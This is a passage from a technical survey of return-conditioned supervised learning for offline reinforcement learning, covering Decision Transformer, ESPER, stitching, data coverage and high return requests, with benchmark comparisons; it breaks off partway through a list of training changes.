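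Recordings often leave out something the recorded people knew. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse a game with two boxes, one holding a prize worth 1 and the other a frog worth −1. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right box, but the recordings show only which box the expert opened and what was in it.

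A policy trained on these recordings opens each box half the time and averages 0, even though every recorded episode returned 1. A request for 1 therefore has perfect coverage, and the recordings seem to involve no chance, since the prize was always in the opened box. The theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes that the recorded choices depended only on a state the policy can see.

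In the recordings, P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the policy opens box 1 at random, its choice gives no information about where the prize is, so P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2. A model that applies the probability from the recordings to its own choice will predict a prize whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

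In the box game the delusion does no further harm, because nobody could win more than half the time without knowing where the prize is. In a task with many steps, the delusion can prevent the policy from learning from its results. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot-machine arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which arm is best, picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

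Suppose a model of this expert picks arm 3 at random. If the expert had picked it, the probability that arm 3 is best would rise from 20% to 60%, and the model makes the same update after its own choice. If the arm then pays nothing, the probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than the 20% before the choice. A model that treated its choice as an intervention would have stayed at 20% after choosing and fallen to 8% after the arm paid nothing.

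Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of model three times for 20 rounds. The model that treated past choices as evidence mostly stuck to a wrong arm in two of its three runs, and in one of these it pulled that arm 19 times and won only five times. The model that treated past choices as interventions ended on the best arm in all three runs.

A Decision Transformer takes its own past actions as input, so if its demonstrators had hidden information, it can mistake those actions for evidence of what a demonstrator knew. The requested return can mislead it too. For example, drivers might hear on the radio whether the road ahead is clear, and drive fast only when it is. If the recordings omit the radio, they show only that fast driving goes with high returns, and a policy trained on them will drive fast on any road when asked for a high return. Ortega and colleagues explain that entering a desired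 return gives the model false evidence about the hidden circumstances. Language models have a similar problem, because they learn from text by people who knew things the text does not mention, and then continue from their own sentences as if such a person had written them.

The problem is small when the policy's observations reveal most of what the demonstrators knew. It can also be solved if an expert is available during training. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and training rewards the model for predicting the expert's action. The model's own action goes into the history, so the model learns that its past actions give no information about the hidden circumstances. This doesn't work with recordings alone, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the episode no longer shows what would have happened. Another episode that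 starts with the model's action may come from different hidden circumstances. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered the recordings-only case an open problem. Even recordings of every possible episode would not solve it without assumptions about what was hidden.

### Changing the request or the labels

The simplest remedy for bad luck is to choose the requested return more carefully. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) notes that in a game of chance, one cannot simply request the best recorded return. It proposes estimating a suitable request for each state, for example with quantile regression, which predicts a return that only a chosen fraction of episodes exceed. In the long-shot game, the return that only the top 1% of plays exceed is 0.99, which is the right request. But this fails if lucky returns are common. In Villaflor and colleagues' example,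 a quarter of the recorded plays returned 10, so a request set at the top 10% would still be 10.

Another option is to change the labels. Russo suggests rescaling returns to between 0 and 1, then marking each episode as a success with probability equal to its return. An episode with a return of 0.99 almost always counts as a success, and one with a return of 0.2 counts a fifth of the time. The chance of success then equals the average return, so a policy that imitates the successes can't have a lower average return than the recorded players.

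In the long-shot game, this policy chooses the sure thing 99% of the time and averages 0.98. But improvement can be slow. In Villaflor and colleagues' example, with both actions equally common in the data, the average return rises only from 2.5 to 3, although 5 is possible. In the game with the rare good action, the returns are already 0 or 1, so the new labels change nothing.

### ESPER and the expected return

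Labelling each episode with the average return of the behaviour it shows, instead of the return it happened to get, would fix all the one-step games above. The safe action in the betting game would have the label 1 and the bets −2.5 and −5, so a policy asked for 1 would never bet. Schmidhuber's 2019 paper had already suggested expected returns for games of chance. (Labels based on estimated advantages average out luck in a similar way, as Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, point out.)

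It is hard to decide which episodes show the same behaviour when each one lasts for hundreds of steps. Paster and colleagues prove a condition that any suitable label must meet. A policy with unlimited data can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing the goal doesn't help to predict what the environment does next, given the history and the action. Returns don't meet this condition in the betting game, because a return of 1 means that the bet won.

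Their method, ESPER, looks for groups of episodes that pass the test:

1. A network reads each episode and assigns it to a group. A second network tries to predict the next state with the help of the group, and a third tries to predict the player's actions. Training pushes the first network to make the second one's predictions worse and the third one's better. The groups should then reflect what the player did and not how lucky they were.
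2. Another network estimates the average return in each group.
3. The policy trains as usual, with this average in place of the actual return.

Paster and colleagues tested it on the betting game and two harder ones. In *Connect Four*, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of neglecting the rightmost column. Half the data came from a player who was close to perfect, and half from one who always played in that column and hoped. In *2048*, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player earned 1 for building a tile worth 128. The best possible average is 1 in every game, and each score is for the best request:

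| Game | Decision Transformer | Plain network with return labels | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Connect Four* | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| *2048* | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages of only three training runs, but most of the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. ESPER also matched requested returns more closely, and could be set to win from 30% to 80% of its games of *2048*. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames brought its results closer to the requests, but did not help the policy with ordinary return labels. On nine deterministic robot tasks, ESPER did about as well as Decision Transformer, averaging 64.2 to Decision Transformer's 62.7.

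ESPER gives up some of the simplicity that made return-conditioning attractive. Its labels are estimates that depend on a good model of the environment. It also trains networks against each other, which makes it sensitive to their settings, and different runs can group the same episodes differently. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) adds that ESPER does not account for random rewards, and that it gives the same label to very different behaviours with the same average return. A policy asked for that return may mix them. Yang and colleagues also found an error in ESPER's original proof, which covered policies that use only the current state. Paster and colleagues corrected the proof, and the guarantee now requires a policy that uses the full history of the episode.

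### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned code, z, that describes the rest of the episode. Without a constraint, z could encode lucky events as well as the player's behaviour. They therefore require z to have zero mutual information with the next reward and with the next state, given the history and the current action. Under this constraint, z can still encode whether the player will bet, but not whether the bet will win.

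At run time, the program draws many codes, estimates the average return of each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. If training is perfect and the recordings reflect how the environment behaves, the policy's average return equals that estimate.

Dichotomy of Control was tested on versions of the game with the rare good action, with 1,000 recorded plays each. A return-conditioned policy and imitation of the successful plays each chose the two actions equally often, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average. In *FrozenLake*, where the player crosses a slippery grid, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer did about equally well when 30% of the recorded moves were random. When 70% were random, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, but Dichotomy of Control still did reasonably well.

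The user of this system relies on a learned estimate of each code's value instead of entering a return. Like a value-based method, the system can therefore choose poorly when its estimates are too high. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching, the problem of combining good parts of different episodes.

### Separate models of the driver and the road

Villaflor and colleagues train one model of how the driver might behave and another of how the surroundings might respond. Each model has up to 16 settings for different behaviours. For example, the driver might follow closely or keep a distance, and the car in front might brake or speed up. The program predicts the return for every pair of settings, up to 256 pairs. It then picks the driving behaviour whose lowest predicted return is highest, carries out the first action, and repeats this at the next step.

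In the simple driving task, this approach averaged 78.5 without a crash, almost the same as the best recorded driver. Planning for the worst case is a sensible way to avoid collisions, but it can be too cautious elsewhere. For example, a worst-case planner would choose a guaranteed return of 3 over an even chance of 2 or 100. Yang and colleagues also object that the settings of the driver model can still contain information about chance events, since nothing in the training removes it.

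The results were less clear in more realistic simulated traffic. In a town that was not in the training data, the separate models completed 96.3% of the routes. Decision Transformer completed 92.0% when asked for the highest recorded return and 96.0% with a hand-tuned request. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based method that does not specifically account for luck, completed 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, the tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4, the separate models 68.5 and implicit Q-learning 66.5. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

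## What the training data must contain

In a game without chance, a return-conditioned policy with unlimited data can earn any return that the recorded players sometimes earned. Real datasets are finite, though, and episodes with the requested return may be rare. Their expected frequency is the coverage, α, which is the behaviour policy's chance of obtaining that return. In the berry game, a request for 5 has a coverage of 3/8, so 800 recorded games would include about 300 such episodes. With a coverage of one in a thousand, they would probably include one or none.

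### How the error grows as coverage falls

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a trained network can be than the ideal policy given by Bayes' rule. The theorem has two conditions:

1. *Coverage.* In every state, the behaviour policy goes on to earn the return entered there with probability at least α. (Their theorem about luck required this only in the starting states.)
2. *Familiar states.* The ideal policy visits no state more than C times as often as the behaviour policy does.

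As before, an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Write L for the network's average error, which is the KL divergence between the ideal action probabilities and the network's, averaged over the states and returns in the data. Then

average return of the ideal policy − average return of the trained policy ≤ (C/α) · H² · √(2L).

The factor 1/α appears because L averages over all the returns in the data, while the user asks for only one. If the requested return makes up 1% of the cases, a network can fail on those cases and still have a low average error. C corrects for states in the same way. The square root comes from converting a KL divergence into a difference between probabilities. One factor of H reflects how much return can be lost, and the other reflects how mistakes accumulate. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same quadratic growth in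 plain imitation. After one mistake, the policy may be in a state unlike any in the data, where it keeps making more mistakes.

Suppose that H = 10, C = 2 and L = 0.00005. If half the episodes earned the requested return, the trained policy falls short of the ideal one by at most 4 points out of 10. If only one in a hundred did, the limit is 200 points, which guarantees nothing. Bringing the limit back to 4 would require an average error 2,500 times smaller. The part of the limit that depends on the amount of data shrinks only with the fourth root of that amount, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

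This is a worst case, because a network can generalise between returns, so it can also learn from low-scoring episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues see this as the main advantage of return conditioning over imitating only the best episodes.

### A game that takes ten billion episodes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a deterministic game with four states in which coverage is tiny. From state 1, the good action leads to state 2 and the bad action to state 3. Staying in state 2 earns 1 point per turn, and staying in state 3 earns half a point. Leaving either one leads to state 4, which earns nothing. The recorded players choose each first action half the time. On each later turn, they stay in state 2 with probability 0.1 and in state 3 with probability 0.5.

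To earn k points, a player needs k stays in a row after the good action, with a chance proportional to 0.1^k, or 2k stays after the bad action, with a chance proportional to 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k. Most players who earned k points therefore started with the bad action, and each extra point requested multiplies the odds of the bad action by 2.5. A request for 0 favours the good first action, but the policy then leaves state 2 immediately.

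The bad action can never earn more than H/2 points, so in a game of 20 turns, a request for more than 10 points would always select the good action. But the recorded players earn that much less than once in 10^10 games, so learning the good first move would take on the order of ten billion games. In general, the number needed is on the order of 10^(H/2), which grows tenfold with every two extra turns. Imitating the best games has the same problem, because most games in any sizeable top fraction would be ones where the player went to state 3.

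A value-based method needs only examples of the individual steps, not a complete episode of good play. In about one game in 20, a player stays in state 2 for a turn, which shows that staying earns a point and leads back to state 2. Working backwards from the end of the game, the method calculates that the good first action can earn 19 points and the bad one 9.5. A few hundred episodes would be plenty if the method treats state 2 as the same state on every turn, so that a stay recorded on turn 2 also counts as evidence about turn 15.

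This is consistent with the theory. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite a guarantee for a value-based algorithm that depends on how much more often the best policy takes each action in each state than the recorded players did. Here the best policy stays in state 2 on 19 turns per game, while the recorded players did so on about one turn in every 18 games. The ratio is about 340, compared with ten billion for the return-conditioned policy. But the value-based guarantee requires stronger assumptions about the network, which must be able to represent the result of every backward step of the calculation. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that value-based methods with deep networks are often unstable in practice and hard to debug.

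### Stitching

Ten billion episodes would be enough in that game, but in other cases no amount of data is enough, because a good episode requires *stitching* together parts of different recorded ones.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a game of three states and two moves. The states can be pictured as a building's main entrance, side entrance and junction. Players who start at the main entrance go left or right at random. Going left gives no reward. Going right leads to the junction, where these players always take an exit that gives no reward. Other players start at the side entrance, walk to the junction and always take an exit that gives a reward of 1. A new player at the main entrance should go right and then take the rewarded exit, but no player in the recordings did both.

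Every recorded episode from the main entrance returned 0, so Bayes' rule does not define a distribution over actions there for a target return of 1. A policy given a target of 0 goes right half the time and then takes the exit that returns 0, because its remaining target is still 0. A value-based method learns from the first group that going right leads to the junction, and from the second group that the junction is worth 1.

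This can only happen when the recordings come from players with different habits. A single player who chose exits at random would eventually go right and take the rewarded one. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) generalize this point in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. If several policies produced the data, some pairs of a starting point and a destination may never occur in the same episode, even though each is common in the data and a route between them exists. They note that researchers also use "stitching" for other abilities, such as finding a good route that is merely rare in the data.

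One remedy, proposed in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, is to enter at each step the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode achieved from the current state, instead of subtracting rewards from the request. In the building, the entries are 0 at the main entrance and 1 at the junction. The policy then goes right half the time and from there always takes the rewarded exit, for an average of 0.5 instead of 0. The paper proves that this method never does worse on average than the usual subtraction. It also proves that a version looking several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support, which in the building gets 1 every time. Previously, only value-based methods had such a guarantee. In experiments on simulated robots and mazes, the method did better than Decision Transformer and RvS.

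The remedy requires a policy that depends only on the current state. Decision Transformer also takes the earlier steps as input, and no recorded player who reached the junction from the main entrance took the rewarded exit. Given that history, the ideal Decision Transformer would never take it, whatever return was requested.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same difference with trained networks. They simulated a small body moving in a plane, with a wall between the start and a goal. Some recorded episodes went upwards from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as value-based methods, while Decision Transformer copied the upward episodes past the turn towards the goal and failed completely. But RvS succeeded by following the usual behaviour until it reached a place where the data showed the way to the goal. It failed too when the researchers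 added episodes that went right from the start.

### The ring of fire

Another test in the same plane varied the coverage while keeping the movements the same. The data were 100 random walks of 400 steps, which tended to drift towards the top right, and the goal was a region in the centre. Brandfonbrener and colleagues scored the walks in three ways:

- *Dense reward.* Each step earns 1 in the goal region, and gradually less with distance from it.
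- *Sparse reward.* Each step earns 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- *Ring of fire.* Each step earns 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

The ring covers more area than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring and ended with a negative return. Hardly any recorded episode had a positive return, and neither Decision Transformer nor RvS learned to achieve one. Both also had difficulty with the sparse reward. They did well with the dense reward, but not as well as implicit Q-learning, a value-based method.

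A random walk contains examples of movement in every direction, whatever the reward function. The ring of fire left those examples in the data but removed the high returns, and return-conditioning depends on the returns. TD3+BC, a simpler value-based method that also imitates the data, was sometimes unstable even here, because the walks did not cover the whole plane.

### Mazes and kitchens

D4RL also includes antmaze, a set of mazes in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only if it reaches a goal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested six methods on several D4RL datasets. Value-based methods did best on most of them, and the gap was widest in the mazes. Emmons and colleagues published detailed scores, where 100 is an expert's score. The last column averages scores on six datasets, including three not shown.

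| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 54.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Imitation of successful episodes | 60.0 | 42.1 | 28.0 | 41.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 65.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| RvS, with a requested reward | 64.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 25.6 |
| RvS, with a requested place | 65.4 | 58.1 | 32.4 | 53.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning, published scores | 74.0 | 61.2 | 15.8 | 50.6 |
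| Conservative Q-learning, run again | 44.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

A lack of successful episodes can't fully explain the poor results of the return-conditioned policies. Imitating only the successful episodes from the same data worked much better, and by Bayes' rule, conditioning on success should produce the same policy. The networks evidently didn't learn all the information that the return labels provided.

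The scores for conservative Q-learning vary even more. The published scores come from an earlier version of the data, and when Emmons and colleagues ran the method themselves, it did worse than Decision Transformer. Other groups had more success. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) measured 71.3 for conservative Q-learning and 66.7 for Decision Transformer in the smallest antmaze. In a simpler set of mazes, conservative Q-learning scored 49.6 to Decision Transformer's 27.9 with dense rewards, and 19.9 to 6.7 with sparse ones. Good value-based methods beat return labels in mazes in several studies, but a poor implementation can erase the whole advantage.

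In D4RL's kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to do things like open a microwave and flip a switch, and the training data are human demonstrations. Plain imitation of these demonstrations averaged 51.5, while RvS with a requested reward averaged 1.0. When Emmons and colleagues instead requested the finished state of the kitchen, RvS averaged 54.0. Adding a return label can therefore make a policy much worse than plain imitation of the same data.

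Return-conditioned policies also do poorly on data from random play, where high returns are rarest. On three datasets of random movements by simulated walking and running bodies, RvS averaged 3.8, Decision Transformer 3.9 and conservative Q-learning 10.1, all of which are low scores.

### Few demonstrations of high quality

Return-conditioning compared most favorably with value-based methods on pen-human, a D4RL dataset of only 25 episodes, most of them good, in which people control a simulated hand that turns a pen. In tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, Decision Transformer scored highest, RvS and implicit Q-learning were about equal, and TD3+BC was very unstable. With so few episodes, most states and actions are missing from the data, and a value-based method has to extrapolate their values. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the value-based methods did about as well as the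 return-conditioned ones.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that Decision Transformer outscored conservative Q-learning on pen-human, by 78.4 to 72.5. But plain imitation scored 85.7 in their study, whereas Brandfonbrener and colleagues had earlier found that return labels improved on it. Scores for these two methods varied by 4 to 7 points between training runs in the newer study, so their order is uncertain.

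Their larger comparison covers many more datasets, all from tasks with no randomness, with five training runs for each. Some of the averages follow, with walking and running scores on the expert scale and robot-arm scores as percentages of successful attempts.

| Task and data | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, rewards at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
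| Walking and running, whole return on the last step | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, data from programs, reward at the end | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, data from one skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robot arm, data from the least skilled people | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

Moving the whole return to the last step halved the score of conservative Q-learning, although the recorded states and actions stayed the same. A value-based method has to pass the reward back through every earlier step, and errors build up as it does. Decision Transformer, by contrast, receives the episode's return as an input at the first step.

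Plain imitation did best on human demonstrations at every level of skill. To investigate this, Bhargava and colleagues compared transformers with and without a return label. When the data came from programs of mixed ability, the label raised the success rate at moving a can from 49% to 93%. It made almost no difference with data from a skilled person (95% without the label and 96% with it), because all of the human episodes had the same return and the label therefore carried no information. A request can have an effect only if the data include failures as well as successes, or at least a range of returns.

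The three methods also responded differently to the amount and quality of the data. When Bhargava and colleagues trained on only the highest-return walking and running episodes, conservative Q-learning reached its top score with about 5% of the data and Decision Transformer with about 20%. Adding lower-return episodes sometimes reduced conservative Q-learning's score, but never Decision Transformer's. On Atari games, five times as much data raised Decision Transformer's score by a factor of 2.5, while a larger network alone did not reliably help.

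Bhargava and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformer is the best choice when rewards are sparse and the data are poor. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) dispute this in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They repeated the tests with late rewards and added a simple method that imitates only the best tenth of the episodes or, on the robot arm, only the successful ones. This method beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine walking and running datasets, averaging 78.2 to 75.4, and on both robot-arm tasks, with average success rates of 89% and 86%. It also trained about three times as fast.

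These leads are small compared with the variation between runs, so the results do not prove that the filter is better. But they show that a lead over conservative Q-learning as large as Decision Transformer's on these tasks doesn't require return labels. In the 2021 scores, imitating the best tenth of the data also matched return-conditioning. When Omori and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data, its average score fell slightly, to 72.9, so it may learn something from the weaker episodes, but not enough to beat the filter.

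### Stitching as generalisation

RvS did well in antmaze when Emmons and colleagues gave it a place to reach instead of a reward. Researchers had designed these mazes to require stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs of start and goal already occurred together in training episodes. A policy could succeed on those pairs by imitating one episode from beginning to end, so the result doesn't by itself show that supervised learning can stitch.

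They built new datasets for the same mazes. Each recorded player stayed within one region, and the regions overlapped. They tested whether policies could reach a goal in a different region from the start. RvS and Decision Transformer both had trouble. Neither ten times as much data (10 million steps in all) nor more layers improved Decision Transformer much. Their theory predicts this, because more episodes from the same players still contain no journeys between the regions. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) starts from the same weakness in policies that imitate journeys to a goal.

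Ghugare and colleagues reduced the gap by changing the goals in the training data:

1. Sort all the recorded states into groups of similar states.
2. Take a training example, which consists of a state, an action and a goal that the player later reached.
3. Pick another recorded state from the same group as that goal, usually from a different episode.
4. Replace the goal with a state that came later in that other episode.

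In the building, one player went right from the main entrance and reached the junction, and another passed through the junction and took the paying exit. The new training example therefore pairs going right from the main entrance with reaching the paying exit. That route works, although no player took all of it.

This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks. It also helped on tasks with images, including one that used returns, where each recorded player had collected one of two keys for a reward of 1 and the target return at test time was 2. The largest gain across ten tasks was a factor of 2.5. The method depends on a good measure of similarity. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together in the data even if the path between them is long, and an example built from them would teach the wrong route.

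### New surroundings

The policies so far have faced new combinations of familiar places, but *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested them in new environments. It compared imitation, return-conditioned sequence models and value-based methods, all trained on recordings, with reinforcement learning that could play new episodes during training. According to an earlier version of the paper, *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the recordings covered a limited number of levels of some simple video games, or a limited set of shopping instructions for a simulated website. The test used new levels and instructions.

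*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that methods that learned from recordings did worse in new environments than methods that learned by playing. This was true even of the value-based methods, so their advantage at stitching does not carry over to new environments. The paper also reports that the diversity of the data mattered more than its size. That agrees with the maze results, where ten times as many steps by the same players made little difference. More data helped a lot in the Atari result, but this doesn't contradict the finding because the test used the same games as the training.

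Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, reach a related conclusion about value-based methods. They find that the learned policy often does badly because it reaches states outside the data, not because it acts inaccurately in familiar ones. Data from worse players who explored more widely can therefore be more useful than data from good players who all played the same way. Such data is hard to use for return-conditioning, which also needs some of those players to have scored well.

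Uneven data can cause trouble for value-based methods too. Many of them, like conservative Q-learning, deliberately lower some of their estimates. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach the centre of a circle. They trained networks with the arm's shoulder at four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and tested them at other points. The right movement is the same from every point, apart from the rotation.

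Lowering the estimates equally at all four points still let the networks do nearly as well as possible at new points, even when the reductions were ten times the highest possible return. When the reductions differed between points, performance fell as the reductions grew. In offline learning, gaps in the data determine which estimates a method lowers, so if the recordings show a movement often at one point and rarely at another, the network can learn a difference that doesn't exist. The most effective remedy tested was training the policy to respond the same way to rotated copies of a situation.

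### Actions that nobody took

Even a policy that stitches perfectly uses only recorded actions. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether Decision Transformer can go beyond those actions. The test has one state, and each action is a number a that earns a reward of 1 − a². The best action is 0, which earns 1. The data include only actions above 0.5 or below −0.5, so every recorded action earned less than 0.75.

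Decision Transformer did not find the better actions in the gap. Predicting a suitable request for each state with a network helps with stitching, but it did not help here. Lin and colleagues succeeded by adding a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action. They take the transformer's action, change it in small steps in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, and use the version with the highest estimate. In their tests on D4RL, adding this procedure to an existing return-conditioned method improved the results on every dataset except the largest of the simpler mazes.

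The one-state test is an easy case for a critic, because the reward follows a smooth curve that a small network can extend across the gap. In general, critics tend to overestimate actions missing from the data, as other value-based methods do. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this to offline training adjusting the estimates only for recorded actions and relying on generalisation for the rest. The paper also argues that ignoring unrecorded actions altogether is too cautious when the best actions are missing from the data.

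## Requests above anything in the data

Users of a return-conditioned policy usually hope that it will do better than the recorded players, so they request more than those players earned. For a simulated hopping robot, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* requests a return of 7,200, although an expert earns about 3,200. What the policy does with a high request depends first on whether any recording matches it. The berry game from the first section, where the best possible return is 5, has an example of each case:

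| Kind of request | Example | Matching recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5, when one recorded game in 1,000 earned it | a few |
| Absent but attainable | 5, when no recorded game earned it | none |
| Unattainable from this state | 5, after gathering on the first two turns | none |
| Impossible | 9 | none |

In the third row, the two berries have reduced the request to 3, but the last turn can only pay 1 or −1.

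A rare request causes the low-coverage problems described in the previous section, but Bayes' rule still gives an answer. In the other three cases, no recorded episode matches the request, so the formula divides by zero and the policy's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates.

In the eight recorded berry games, digging came first in a third of the games that returned 1, half of those that returned 3, and two thirds of those that returned 5. These points lie on a straight line, which reaches 100% at a return of 9. A network that continued the line would always dig first when asked for 9, while one that levelled off after 5 would dig first two thirds of the time. Both fit the recordings perfectly, so the training loss does not favor either.

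An excessive request also moves further from the data as the episode goes on. Suppose a robot earns 3 points per step for 1,000 steps, and the user asks for 5,000. With ten steps left, the robot has earned 2,970 and the return-to-go is 2,030, although the robot will earn only about 30 more. In RvS, which uses the average reward per remaining step, the request has risen from 5 per step to 203.

### What trained networks do

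Chen and colleagues report that in the Atari game *Seaquest*, Decision Transformer earned more than the highest return in its data when it was given target returns above that maximum. They present this as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the data for this game were poor, so the best recorded episode was easier to beat than an expert's would have been. Decision Transformer itself scored only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100.

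*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested such requests on a simulated walking robot, using three D4RL datasets: one from a mediocre policy, one that mixed that policy's episodes with an expert's, and a replay dataset of episodes recorded while a policy was learning to reach the mediocre level. Most episodes in the replay dataset had low returns.

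On the first two datasets, both RvS and Decision Transformer performed well even when the requested return exceeded the recorded returns. On the replay data, RvS improved as the request rose towards the recorded maximum, but its performance collapsed soon after the request passed it. Decision Transformer's performance levelled off and did not collapse.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested RvS on nine tasks (three robots with three datasets each), always requesting an expert's return. It averaged 64.6, compared with the 71.7 that Emmons and colleagues had reported after tuning the request for each task. It failed mostly on the running robot, where it scored 16.2 with the mediocre data and −0.4 with the replay data, about what random movement would score.

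Decision Transformer averaged 66.7, hardly better than RvS. It did much better on the running robot, averaging 54.7 against RvS's 33.1, but worse on the walking and hopping robots, where it averaged 72.7 against RvS's 80.4. Levelling off protected Decision Transformer from the worst failures but did not make it better than RvS elsewhere.

### The DT-Concat test

Nguyen and colleagues suspected the difference came from how the request enters the network. Decision Transformer receives the request and the state as separate items. Its attention layers, which determine how much each item contributes to a prediction, can give the request little weight and still predict the action well from the states. RvS has no such layers, and the request is always part of its input.

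Nguyen and colleagues built a version of Decision Transformer, called DT-Concat, that joins the request and the state into one token. Over ten training runs, its return depended strongly on the request and fell quickly once the request exceeded the returns in the data. They conclude that the original model avoids collapse because it can ignore an unfamiliar request.

The experiment shows that keeping the request separate matters, but does not show exactly why. A network cannot learn from the recordings to ignore unfamiliar requests specifically, because the training data contains none. It may instead rely only weakly on any request, or stop responding once the requested number is large enough.

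Normalization could produce the second effect. Decision Transformer turns the request into a vector and rescales it to a standard size. As the request grows, the rescaled vector approaches a fixed one, so later layers receive almost the same input for two very large requests. If the request and the state share a vector, as in DT-Concat, a large request can also leave the state with little influence. DT-Concat's collapse fits either explanation.

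Not every network that mixes the request with the state collapses. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* removes the separate return item and feeds the return into the representation of the state, either before or after the transformer. On the hopping robot, with the request of 7,200, its network scored 99.4 with the mediocre data and 92.5 with the replay data. How a network combines the request and the state evidently matters too.

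### Reliable or insensitive?

Nguyen and colleagues consider a policy reliable if its performance does not fall when the request exceeds the data. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, treat a similar flat response as a fault. They tested several return-conditioned models and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. On the running robot, the models behaved almost the same whatever the request.

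The two papers describe the same behaviour above the recorded maximum. A policy that ignores every request is perfectly reliable in the first sense, and so is plain imitation. The useful distinction is between policies that follow requests within the recorded range before levelling off and policies whose results don't change with the request at all.

Yang and Zhang measure return matching by requesting returns from the bottom to the top of the benchmark's scale, in steps of 100 points. They then calculate the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The requests go up to expert level even when the data contain nothing close to it, so the measure combines failure to follow familiar requests with failure to exceed the data.

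Decision Transformer scored 36.6 on the running robot's replay data in the 2021 tests. A policy that matched every request up to 36.6 and then levelled off would have an error of about 29, while a policy that scored 36.6 whatever the request would have an error of about 32. Decision Transformer's measured error of 30.9 is too close to both to show whether it followed the requests it could have met. In their plots, Chen and colleagues found almost perfect matching on these data, whereas Yang and Zhang found almost none on the same robot.

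The comparison across all nine tasks is more informative. The scores in the last column are for high requests.

| Method | Average matching error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| QT, which also maximizes a critic's estimate | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| QCS, which also uses a critic's estimate | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, which uses a critic to rank actions | 9.0 | 95.2 |

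QT and QCS show that a policy can score well but match requests badly. Yang and Zhang explain that such methods push the policy towards actions with high estimated values even when the user asks for a low return. This is fine for a user who always wants the highest score, but it makes the methods unsuitable for someone who wants a moderate return.

### Giving high requests a meaning

Nguyen and colleagues propose two changes to training. The first, trajectory weighting, makes high-return episodes appear more often. They sort the episodes into 20 bins by return, then draw from each bin with a probability proportional to

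f / (f + λ) · exp(−(r_max − r) / w),

where f is the bin's share of the episodes, r is its average return and r_max is the highest return in the data. With their setting of λ = 0.01, the first factor is 0.91 for a bin with 10% of the episodes and 0.09 for a bin with 0.1%. Each episode in the smaller bin therefore appears about ten times as often as one in the larger bin, before the second factor is applied. The second factor is a tilt towards high returns. They set w to the gap between the highest return and the 90th percentile, so a bin at that percentile gets 37% as much weight from this factor as one at the maximum.

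Weighting episodes by return trains the network more on high returns, but it doesn't change the Bayes answer for the starting state, because episodes with the same return get the same weight. It also can't provide an answer for a return that no episode reached.

The second change, conservative regularization, does supply one:

1. Take a training episode from the top 5% by return.
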